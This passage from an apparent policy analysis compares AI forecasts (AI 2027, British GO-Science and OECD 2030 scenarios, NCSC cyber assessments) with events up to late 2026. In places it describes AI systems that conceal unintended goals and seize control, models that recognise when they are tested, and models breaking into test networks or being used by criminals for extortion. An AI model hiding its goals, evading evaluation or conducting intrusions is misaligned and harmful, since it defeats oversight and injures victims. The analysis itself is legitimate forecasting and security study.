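Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, whose two versions then gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder. The authors pointed out that this still left a roughly 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027. They also defended the faster curve, arguing that if AI is ever to do everything people can, the upper limit on task length must disappear at some date, which never happens with a constant doubling time. They added that going from one-year to two-year projects may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day projects. They agreed that more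 data would be better but did not want to leave out an important factor just because nobody could yet measure it.

Growth in METR's time horizons has since sped up, as "AI 2027" forecast. This doesn't establish that growth will follow the forecast's particular curve, and titotal was right that the evidence for it was missing when the model came out. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) largely concede the underlying weakness. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to automated coding, and that disagreements about the curve can produce vastly different dates. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, but the data for this come largely from programmers' estimates of their own speedup.

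The forecast's contributors also disagreed with each other. FutureSearch (2025) expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, but the story gives a single date and does not show this disagreement.

### What detail adds and what it costs

Each detail in a story is one more thing that has to happen. The probability of a whole chain is the product of its steps, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

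P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* treats the scenario as a series of hurdles, the first of which is building a superhuman coder. The figures below apply the same approach to the first ending. The 40% is the top of the range the authors quoted in 2025, and the other figures are invented.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of the story so far |
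|---|---|---|
| AI automates programming by the end of 2027 | 40% | 40% |
| This produces superintelligence within about a year | 50% | 20% |
| The AI has goals its developers did not intend, and hides them | 50% | 10% |
| Companies and governments press on | 70% | 7% |
| The AI takes control | 60% | 4% |

Each step looks plausible, but the whole chain has about one chance in 25. Adding a named rival, a stolen model and a date for every event would make the story more convincing but even less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this effect in 1982. They asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in American–Soviet relations, and another group for the probability of the break alone. The first group gave the higher probability, although the break alone must be at least as likely because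 it could happen with or without an invasion.

Multiplication can also mislead in the other direction. Someone who thinks each step makes the next very likely might give all five a probability of 80%, which makes the whole story 33% likely. The outcome is also more likely than this particular story, since AI could escape control in 2031 by another route. The 2021 post was a better guide to 2026 than most of what people wrote in 2021, yet if each of its 35 graded claims had independently had a 54% chance of coming true, the chance of all of them doing so would have been about one in two billion.

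Kokotajlo told Collier that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims, and recommends using stories alongside ordinary forecasts. Writing a story can expose a gap in the author's reasoning or raise a new question. The 2021 post, for instance, considered how companies would train chatbots to talk about their own feelings, which later became an issue for developers. These benefits go mainly to the writer, who has to make the events fit together. Readers see only the finished story, and some accepted the 2021 chapters without noticing where they led, which suggests that it is easy to agree with each step and misjudge the whole. It would help to print a probability beside each major step and to include a second story that starts from the same facts but ends differently for reasons other than one decision.

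### Political attention

In May 2025, weeks after *AI 2027* was published, Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in an interview about the AI arms race with China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on *The Guardian*. Vance doubted that the United States could pause if China did not. *AI 2027* presents the race as the route to disaster, but a politician can read it as a reason to win the race, and that reading may help bring about what the forecast describes.

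Experts disagreed about "AI 2027". Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, recommended it as a way to notice important questions. Malcolm Murray, one of that report's authors, told *The Guardian* that the inertia of the real world would delay complete change in society. Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction. When the forecasters moved their dates later, a Romanian news outlet ran a headline saying that the end of the world had been postponed, treating the median date for automated coding as a date for human extinction.

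This attention is much easier to document than any effect on policy. The authors have since turned to recommendations. Their next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo insists it is a proposal and not a prediction. In November the group called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Officials may reasonably wonder whether people who campaign for a pause will favour early dates. It is some reassurance that the same authors published later dates throughout 2025, although doing so weakened their case.

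## The British and OECD scenarios for 2030

*AI 2027* follows one course of events in great detail. Governments more often prepare for AI with a set of contrasting scenarios and test their plans against each one. Britain published a set in 2025 and replaced it in 2026, when the OECD and Canada also published theirs. Britain and the OECD deliberately did not say how likely each scenario was, so nobody can score their sets the way forecasting contests score answers. But both sets contain claims about how AI would develop, some of which are already out of date.

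### Five uncertainties and 32 combinations

GO-Science, the office that supports the British government's chief scientific adviser, began work on its scenarios in 2023 and explains its method in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government took part through workshops and reviews. They and the staff identified 27 aspects of AI's future that were hard to predict, such as how far AI would act without supervision and whether chip supplies would hold up. They then grouped these into five critical uncertainties and gave each one two opposite outcomes for 2030.

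| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement, under human oversight | Early human-level AI that sets its own goals |
| Ownership and access | Mainly large companies control the models | More start-ups and open-source developers build them |
| Safety | Safety measures lag behind AI's abilities | Safety measures keep pace |
| Use | Few attractive products and a wary public | AI is part of many daily routines |
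| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources and regulate differently | Countries share resources and align their rules |

GO-Science admits that allowing only two outcomes for each of the five uncertainties is unrealistic, but doing so limits the number of combinations to 32 (2⁵).

The team shortened the list using general morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky devised for problems with many interacting parts. Analysts compare outcomes two at a time and discard every combination containing a pair that could not plausibly occur together. People can judge a pair more easily than a whole scenario, and they can debate each pair separately. The method also saves work when there are many outcomes. Five uncertainties with five outcomes each would give 3,125 combinations but only 250 pairs.

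GO-Science lists the pairs that its experts found most coherent, but not the ones it struck out, so the example below uses two invented exclusions. It covers only three of the uncertainties. The experts associated safe systems with high use, because people and businesses trust them more, and with high cooperation, because countries need to agree on safety rules. Suppose a team goes further and rules out any scenario that combines unsafe AI with high use or with high cooperation.

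| Safety | Use | Cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | High | High | Kept |
| Safe | High | Low | Kept |
| Safe | Low | High | Kept |
| Safe | Low | Low | Kept |
| Unsafe | High | High | Out, for both reasons |
| Unsafe | High | Low | Out, because of high use |
| Unsafe | Low | High | Out, because of high cooperation |
| Unsafe | Low | Low | Kept |

Five of the eight combinations remain. With all five uncertainties, there are 32 combinations, and each excluded pair would rule out eight of them, though the exclusions might overlap. GO-Science must therefore have excluded at least three pairs to reach its shortlist of 13. The experts' votes then helped the team choose five scenarios that were varied and interesting enough to develop.

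Ruling out combinations that seem contradictory can also rule out what later happens. Hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots while developers still had no reliable way to make models act as intended, yet none of the five final scenarios combined high use with poor safety. That combination seems contradictory if people choose products for their safety. GO-Science may have dropped it in the elimination, in the vote or when it wrote the stories.

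### The 2023 scenarios

GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on the five uncertainties. A high score for access means that many people can obtain and adapt the best models.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI: open-source developers release powerful agents | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce: capable but narrow systems replace workers | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
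| AI "Wild West": many moderately capable systems, widely misused | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge: a company launches what it calls AGI | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints: slow progress and bored investors | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

All five scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and consider what it would change. GO-Science also left out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts thought that reaching one would require government action. The set is therefore useful for finding problems but represents the full range of outcomes poorly. The lack of a favourable future also affected a small public consultation, in which 32 people each attended two workshops to discuss the scenarios. They liked "AI Disappoints" best because it was the only one that did not frighten them.

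The team worked quickly so that the scenarios could inform the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and warned that it might therefore have missed some evidence or perspectives. At the summit, 28 countries endorsed a declaration on managing AI risks together, but nobody can separate the scenarios' influence on the declaration from that of the other preparations. GO-Science published a companion paper on risks in October 2023. The full scenario report is dated January 2024 but did not become public until April 2025. By then, OpenAI and DeepSeek had released reasoning models.

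### What the first set foresaw and missed

For each scenario, GO-Science listed "key turning points in 2025" that would lead towards it. These are the easiest parts to check.

| Scenario | Turning point for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts supplies of advanced chips | No such disruption |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source researchers succeed with systems that need less computing power | Largely right: DeepSeek's model in January |
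| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Developers turn from general to narrow systems | Leading developers kept building general models |
| AI "Wild West" | Cheap, capable AI from authoritarian states sells abroad, though many users are cautious | Right: Chinese models spread widely |
| AI "Wild West" | Criminals can buy AI tools made for phishing | Right, but such tools were already on sale in 2023 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A new model architecture ends doubts about further progress | Partly right: reasoning models did this without a new architecture |
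| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | An AI-driven medical breakthrough wins over the public | No |
| AI Disappoints | Investors flee, causing a brief financial crisis | Wrong: outside funding for AI companies more than tripled |

Three of the eight turning points were right or largely right, and one was partly right. As a set, they could hardly have been more accurate, because they come from scenarios that contradict one another. For example, AI companies could not attract record investment and suffer an investment bust in the same year. The successes came from different scenarios, which fits GO-Science's warning that the real future would contain elements of several. That warning is sensible, but almost any outcome would have fitted it.

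The scenarios were better at identifying issues than at dating them. In "Knife's Edge", testers cannot tell whether a system is safe or behaves well only because it recognises the test. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it suspected it was being tested. But the scenario placed both this problem and systems that could work on one task for days or weeks close to 2030. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", capable agents also arrive only in the late 2020s, and they come from open-source developers. Such agents had arrived by 2026, mainly from large companies.

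GO-Science also described "wildcards", which it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. In one, people withdraw from society because AI companions meet their social needs. In another, a movement demands protection for AI systems that may be conscious. A third is superintelligence. By 2026 GO-Science had moved versions of all three into its main scenarios, and dependence on companions appeared even in the least disruptive one. The 2023 team had underestimated how soon officials would need to take these developments seriously.

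### The 2026 revision

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026, replaced the first set of scenarios. GO-Science wrote it with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They kept the method and most of the uncertainties but rewrote the evidence and every scenario.

The main change to the method was to treat AI use and job losses as separate uncertainties, after reviewers pointed out that the two are different. An office can use AI for almost everything and still employ the same number of people. This brought the number of uncertainties to six. Combining the two extremes of each would give 64 scenarios, but the team developed four of its five new scenarios from old ones.

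| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

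GO-Science changed "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn" because it now thought AI unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the most advanced abilities took longer to arrive. Companies could still find new ways to build existing models into products. The team raised the access score because it expected freely available models to remain useful and easy to adapt. (The annex listing the changes gives the new score as 2, but the scenario itself gives 3.) The team lowered the score for use from 2 to 1, the lowest it considered plausible by 2030.

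In "Transformation Economy", the score for use rose from 3 to 5, because AI could hardly cause widespread job losses unless most firms adopted it. "Take-Off" absorbed "Unpredictable Advanced AI", and its safety score fell from 4 to 1. In this scenario, the leading system has acquired hidden goals during training, and officials competing with China dismiss the warnings. Its combination of high use and poor safety fills the gap in the 2023 set. "Augmented Growth" is the most favourable scenario in either set. AI does most of what a remote worker could do, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved, and unemployment stays stable. The 2023 scores could not have represented this future clearly, because a single uncertainty covered both the use of AI and its effect on jobs.

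The scores from the two years are not comparable because GO-Science moved the whole scale. According to the annex, the capability score of "AI 'Wild West'" fell from 3 to 1 when it became "Open Frontier", even though the newer scenario describes much more capable AI. In "AI 'Wild West'", the main advance was convincing text, video and voices, while in "Open Frontier" AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. An official who compared only the scores would wrongly conclude that GO-Science now expected less AI progress.

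### Testing a policy, and the evidence of use

GO-Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, a team chooses a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. The second is to add a shock, such as the failure of a safety check that everyone had relied on. The third is the stress test. The table below shows an invented policy tested against the 2026 scenarios. The policy offers a fixed number of retraining places to office workers who lose their jobs to AI.

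| Scenario | Job market in 2030 | Result for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Losses mainly in junior and routine roles | Many places stay empty |
| Open Frontier | Layoffs in finance, technology and professional services, and new jobs often pay less | Well used, but earnings still fall |
| Augmented Growth | Stable unemployment and many new jobs overseeing AI | Works if the courses teach those jobs |
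| Transformation Economy | Recession-level unemployment, and only half of those replaced find work | Far too few places |
| Take-Off | Even higher unemployment, but rapid growth | Far too few places, though there is more wealth to tax |

The team could link the number of places to redundancies. It could also add courses in care or skilled manual work, since new jobs in the two harshest scenarios depend on physical skill or human contact. It could make either change without knowing which scenario will come true.

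It is harder to establish how often officials do this. GO-Science says departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios and that demand is regular. Thirteen government bodies also contributed to workshops for the 2026 scenarios. But GO-Science describes only one case of a department using either set, at the Department of Health and Social Care, and it involved the 2026 scenarios.

The health department thought the important question was how the health system would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. It therefore assumed that AI would be highly capable, chose only the scenarios "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", and extended each further into the future. Staff examined what each would mean for hospitals, care services, patients, workers and equality. They also interviewed clinicians, regulators, researchers and others to check whether the scenarios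 were credible and what was missing from them.

This is a careful adaptation, but leaving out the two slow scenarios weakened the test. Suppose the department planned to train fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read most scans. That plan would be most likely to fail if AI remained unreliable or hospitals adopted it slowly, and the department examined neither condition. The case study also doesn't mention any decision that changed as a result.

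Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) also describes how departments could use the scenarios but reports no actual use. The chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wants the whole government to adopt them as a shared baseline. This would stop ministries from unknowingly planning on contradictory assumptions, but any omission by GO-Science would affect every department.

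### Four trajectories and nine scales

The OECD set covers less ground but describes AI's abilities more precisely. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe only how capable AI might become and treat its ownership and social effects as background. They reviewed research, interviewed experts and extended past trends, using evidence up to October 2025. Their working paper does not represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries.

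| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Write detailed prompts, supply context and check results |
| Progress Slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Define tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress Continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Set goals and limits |
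| Progress Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks | Collaborate where necessary |

Hobbs and colleagues describe each scenario with the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that it published in a trial version in 2025. The scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (judging one's own reasoning), learning and memory, vision, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. On each scale, level 5 is equivalent to human performance. The OECD placed the best AI systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on all nine.

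Separate scales are useful because AI improves unevenly. A transport ministry can look at vision and robotics, and an education ministry at language and problem solving. Hobbs and colleagues also give each scenario two variants with different strengths. "Progress Continues", for example, has "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI".

The scales stop at level 5, which is human performance, so they cannot show how far a system exceeds it, even though one of the variants is superintelligence. A single level can also hide large differences within one ability. An AI system might prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century and still misjudge an ordinary business problem, though both tasks count as problem solving.

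### Part of the International AI Safety Report

The four scenarios reached more readers through the International AI Safety Report 2026, which came out the same month. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs this review of what AI can do, its risks and how developers and governments can manage them. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel.

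According to the OECD, the working paper contributed "empirical foresight" to the review. The two teams worked together, and Bengio contributed to the OECD paper as an outside expert. Bengio and colleagues reproduce the scenarios in discussing progress up to 2030 and explain how each could come about. Progress might stall, for instance, if larger training runs and stronger reasoning systems bring diminishing returns, developers cannot get enough computing power, investment drops sharply or nobody finds a major new algorithm. Governments can watch for each of these causes long before 2030, which makes the scenario more useful to them.

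The British and OECD scenarios resemble each other, but this is weak evidence that either set is right, because the two are not fully independent. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also advised on or reviewed the British revision, and a member of Britain's AI Security Institute contributed to the OECD paper. The British description of continued progress shares some wording with the OECD's, including a reference to tasks that take a person a month.

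### Both sets in December 2026

The OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario, in which AI remains roughly as capable as it was in 2025, is no longer possible as written, fourteen months after the OECD's evidence ended. Progress accelerated in 2026, so AI has already passed that level. A plateau could still begin in 2027, but at a higher level.

"Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues" are harder to test, because the result depends on the success rate required of AI. Hobbs and colleagues chart their scenarios by the length of software task that AI completes with 80% success. METR's best result at that success rate in May 2026 was just over three hours. Its better-known figure of 16 hours is for 50% success, and using it here would overstate AI's progress by more than two doublings.

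AI needs a little under six doublings to go from three hours to a working month of 167 hours. If each doubling took seven months, as METR first estimated, that would happen in about September 2029, and "Progress Continues" would be a fair name for the scenario. At METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months, it would happen in early 2028. Reaching a working month only at the end of 2030 would require a doubling time of between nine and ten months, so the OECD's "Progress Continues" scenario would now be a marked slowdown.

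This comparison covers only software tasks that a computer can score. Agents inside AI companies reach 80% success only on much shorter jobs, so an employer could still reasonably think that the two slower scenarios describe AI at work. GO-Science gives a similar warning about its own scenarios, which it did not simply extrapolate from METR's data.

The results also differ by subject. In the slowest British scenarios, AI in 2030 still has trouble producing new insights, and it far outperforms experts in mathematics only in the scenarios where progress continues. AI systems were proving famous conjectures within months of GO-Science's publication, so the lower end of the British range was soon out of date for mathematics. Factory robots that adapt to changing conditions, which also appear only in the scenarios with continued progress, remain uncommon.

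Hobbs and colleagues anticipated this unevenness. They expected the fastest progress where developers can check answers automatically, as in mathematics, but did not know whether such gains would carry over to other kinds of reasoning. This conditional claim has proved more informative than the four scenarios, because officials could use it to decide where to look first. In December 2026, AI's results are strong on digital tasks and weaker in the physical world, which most resembles the "Digital-Only AI" variant.

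They were less successful at forecasting computing power. They thought the amount used to train models to reason could not keep growing at its recent rate, and that growth would probably slow by 2026. Overall AI progress sped up that year, whether or not growth in computing power slowed.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

GO-Science treats the likelihood of its scenarios as outside the scope of its work. It argues that AI involves deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that neither more data nor calculation can resolve this. Hobbs and colleagues give a similar reason, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict progress to 2030. The evidence available to them conflicted. Randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company found that programmers completed tasks 26% faster with AI tools, and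 a separate trial found a 30% improvement, but in METR's trial experienced programmers worked about 20% more slowly with them.

There are also technical reasons to leave probabilities out of the British set. The five scenarios overlap, and the real future may move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. Each is so detailed that it has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written. They also assume the British government does nothing new, which GO-Science itself called implausible. A single percentage beside "Take-Off" would hide these problems, and a minister might plan only for the scenario with the highest number.

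These reasons apply much less to the OECD's four trajectories, which are broad classes arranged from slow to fast. With clear boundaries, they could cover every outcome without overlapping. Data can also reduce some of the uncertainty, since about a year of new data ruled out a plateau at the level of 2025. Even rough probabilities from October 2025 would have let readers judge how much to change their minds after the events of 2026. Without probabilities, almost nothing could prove the OECD's range wrong, because it runs from no progress at all to AI that surpasses people.

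People still judge how likely scenarios are when no probabilities are given. When the health department set aside "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", it treated them as too unlikely or too unimportant to plan for, but it did not have to defend a number. A reader who gives all five scenarios equal attention is in effect giving each a 20% chance. GO-Science makes such judgements too. One of its key findings is that a few companies will probably continue to dominate frontier AI, yet in "Open Frontier" many companies and countries compete at the frontier. GO-Science evidently considers that part of the scenario unlikely but does not say so where it describes the scenario.

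A department can often avoid the dispute by asking how likely a scenario would have to be for a policy to pay off. Suppose it would cost £200 million to prepare a system of emergency income support, and that having the system ready would save £1 billion if unemployment reached recession levels. These figures are invented. If p is the chance of such unemployment, preparation is worth the money when:

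p × £1 billion > £200 million, or p > 20%

Officials then need to agree only on whether the chance is above or below 20%, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact figure. If some say 30% and others 60%, they can stop arguing and prepare the system. If their estimates range from 5% to 40%, the disagreement affects the decision, and they can ask forecasters about it.

Forecasters are better suited to narrow questions than to whole scenarios. They could estimate the chance that unemployment among office workers will pass a given level by 2029, or that a freely available model will lead a particular benchmark. Bengio and colleagues already publish dated forecasts for a mathematics test alongside the OECD's scenarios. Publishing both still makes officials consider futures they would rather ignore, which is the scenarios' main advantage, and also gives them some claims that can later prove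 wrong.

GO-Science also tells teams to ask how they would know which scenario they were moving towards, but leaves them to choose the measures. Sarma and colleagues suggest indicators such as the cost of training runs and whether larger runs still produce better models. They advise against making these automatic "trip wires", because thresholds are hard to set in advance and the right response depends on circumstances. They also observe that no single AI milestone has dramatically changed policy so far. That may equally be a reason to commit to something beforehand, since officials who only monitor the indicators can always wait for more evidence. A trigger that required a review, but not a particular policy, would largely meet the objection. In the income support example, the department could agree to reconsider its estimate if redundancies among office workers rose for three quarters in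 a row.

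## Britain's two-year assessment of AI and cyberattacks

GO-Science and the OECD left probabilities out of their scenarios for 2030, but British intelligence analysts have to state them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that helps protect British networks, has published three assessments of how AI will affect cyberattacks. The January 2024 assessment covers the period to 2025, the May 2025 one covers the period to 2027, and the November 2026 one covers the period to 2028. Many of the judgements in the first two can now be checked against public evidence.

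Unlike a scenario, an intelligence assessment makes separate claims about what will happen and gives the likelihood of each. NCSC bases its claims partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders cannot inspect all the evidence, but they can compare the claims with later events.

### Seven phrases and their percentages

British intelligence analysts choose from seven phrases, which *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines:

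| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | About 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts express probability in phrases because most of their judgements do not rest on numerical data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. They give each phrase a set meaning because readers would otherwise interpret it in their own way. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalls a 1951 report that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but colleagues who had approved the sentence had taken it to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

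Summaries of NCSC's assessments still change its probability terms. In November 2026 NCSC judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. The summary by the trade association techUK, *NCSC Annual Review*, uses "likely", which denotes a lower range of probability. The Straits Times' headline about the same report, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, suggests near certainty.

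"Unlikely" is also easy to misread, because it can mean a chance as high as one in three. An "unlikely" event can therefore still justify preparation. In the scenario example, emergency income support was worth having ready at any chance above 20%.

Analysts can add a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence, which reflects the quality of their evidence and how quickly the subject is changing. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 paper includes one. Because AI is so volatile, such ratings would have helped readers see which judgements were most likely to change.

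### The 2024 judgements

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the NCSC mainly argued that attackers would use AI to improve their existing methods. It expected unskilled criminals, who could now write convincing fraudulent emails, to gain the most, and well-resourced states to be best placed to use AI in advanced operations.

| Judgement | Probability phrase | Position in December 2026 |
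|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certainly | Plausible, but no public count isolates AI's share |
| Only attackers with good data, expertise and resources make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely | Doubtful |
| More advanced uses arrive before 2025 | Unlikely | No clear public case by then |
| Better access for novices adds to the ransomware threat | Likely | Not scorable: AI's contribution is unknown |
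| Criminal and commercial markets spread AI-enabled tools | Almost certainly | Right, though some were on sale in 2023 |

The doubt about sophisticated use comes from a case that Anthropic reported in August 2025. A single criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The criminal used a commercial AI product and did not need a private collection of training data. NCSC had partly allowed for this by calling it a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread.

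NCSC also assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, and advised keeping that assumption under review. The caveat was sensible, but it makes it harder to judge the paper's accuracy. OpenAI released its first reasoning model eight months later, and it is unclear whether that was such a breakthrough, because the paper defines transformative AI as a system with "transformative impact on society".

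### The 2025 judgements

The minister Pat McFadden presented the next paper as a declassified intelligence assessment, Tech Monitor reported. These are the main judgements in NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*:

| Judgement | Probability phrase | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of an intrusion more effective, so attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certainly | Supported by NCSC's reports from autumn 2026 |
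| AI tools increase attacks on systems that lack available security fixes | Almost certainly | Supported by the same reports |
| The most significant advance is in finding and exploiting software flaws | Highly likely | Supported, mainly by tests and defenders' discoveries |
| AI-enabled tools reach a wider range of attackers | Highly likely | Supported |
| A divide opens between systems that keep pace and many that do not | Almost certainly | Plausible, but NCSC set no measure |
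| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Not met |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Not yet scorable |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | Models succeeded in a simulation, but real attacks are not yet scorable |

Most of the judgements look accurate so far, but several were easy to get right. Of the seven statements with a probability phrase in the paper's list of key judgements, five use "almost certainly". Some describe a change that was already happening, so a forecaster who expected it to continue would have done about as well. Much of the evidence for the judgements also comes from NCSC, which made them. This has some of the same disadvantages as letting the organisers of Japan's survey choose who judges its old forecasts.

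The judgement on full automation was riskier, but it was not one of the key judgements. It appeared further down the paper, which explained that skilled attackers would have to stay involved while they automated parts of their work. The paper also warned that "technical surprise is likely", which in official terms means a chance of about 55% to 75%.

### What models did in tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber ability with a version of METR's time horizon, using an 80% success rate and tasks that cover some of the skills an attacker needs. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

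In November 2025 AISI estimated that these time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and METR's results for software over a similar period implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both cyber trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or an isolated jump.

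The tests were no longer hard enough to settle the question. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. Without that limit, the models failed too rarely for AISI to calculate a time horizon. However, most of the human completion times were expert estimates, and AISI had few measured times for the longest tasks.

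AISI also tests whether models can carry out long, multi-step attacks on simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one simulation in six of ten attempts and a harder one in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

A stronger result followed in the autumn. AISI had built a better-protected network called Zero Energy and had not deliberately planted a way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and the network did not perfectly match a working company's. NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result did not show that AI could reliably break into any well-protected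 organisation or evade a capable security team.

### What attackers did

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions in each operation. This fits NCSC's judgement six months earlier that skilled people would stay involved, although the people in this case did much less than that wording might suggest.

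In autumn 2026 the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen significantly since September, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some organisations lost services and others had their systems breached. The attackers worked faster, more persistently and at low cost, but exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC had predicted this pattern in 2025.

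AI has also found new weaknesses, although in the clearest public case it was defenders who used it. In October 2026, PHP, a programming language behind most websites, needed emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC sent British organisations 110,000 notifications and warnings about the flaws.

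National incident counts do not help much in scoring the assessments. *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review* (2025) reports a 50% rise in "highly significant" incidents within a year. The broader category of nationally significant incidents numbered 204 in the 2025 review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*, and 80 in the 2026 review. But in April 2026 NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, called the numbers "fairly steady", so the two totals may not be comparable. They also include attacks that did not use AI. The dates in ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* show that the 2026 review stops at the end of August, just before the reported rise.

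NCSC's wording leaves it unclear whether its judgement on full automation has failed. It wrote that the "development" of such attacks was unlikely, without defining "advanced" or saying whether a test would count. If breaking into Zero Energy counts, the event has happened. If a criminal or a state must do the same to a defended organisation, public evidence does not settle whether it has happened. HeadTopics' *Cybersécurité IA*, which summarises a Belgian broadcaster's report, mentions AI-assisted attacks on a British ministry, the Canadian government and the European Commission, but "assisted" could cover anything from drafting an email to running the whole operation. The deadline is also unclear, because "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

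Even a clearly wrong judgement would be weak evidence of how well calibrated the analysts are, because assessing calibration fairly requires many judgements and NCSC publishes only a few in each paper.

### Can an assessment every 16 months keep pace?

Nearly 16 months separated the 2024 and 2025 papers, and almost 18 months passed before NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* followed in November 2026. AISI's two doubling times imply this much growth in cyber time horizons over those intervals and over the longest reading of the 2025 paper's window:

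| Period | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 4 times | 11 times |
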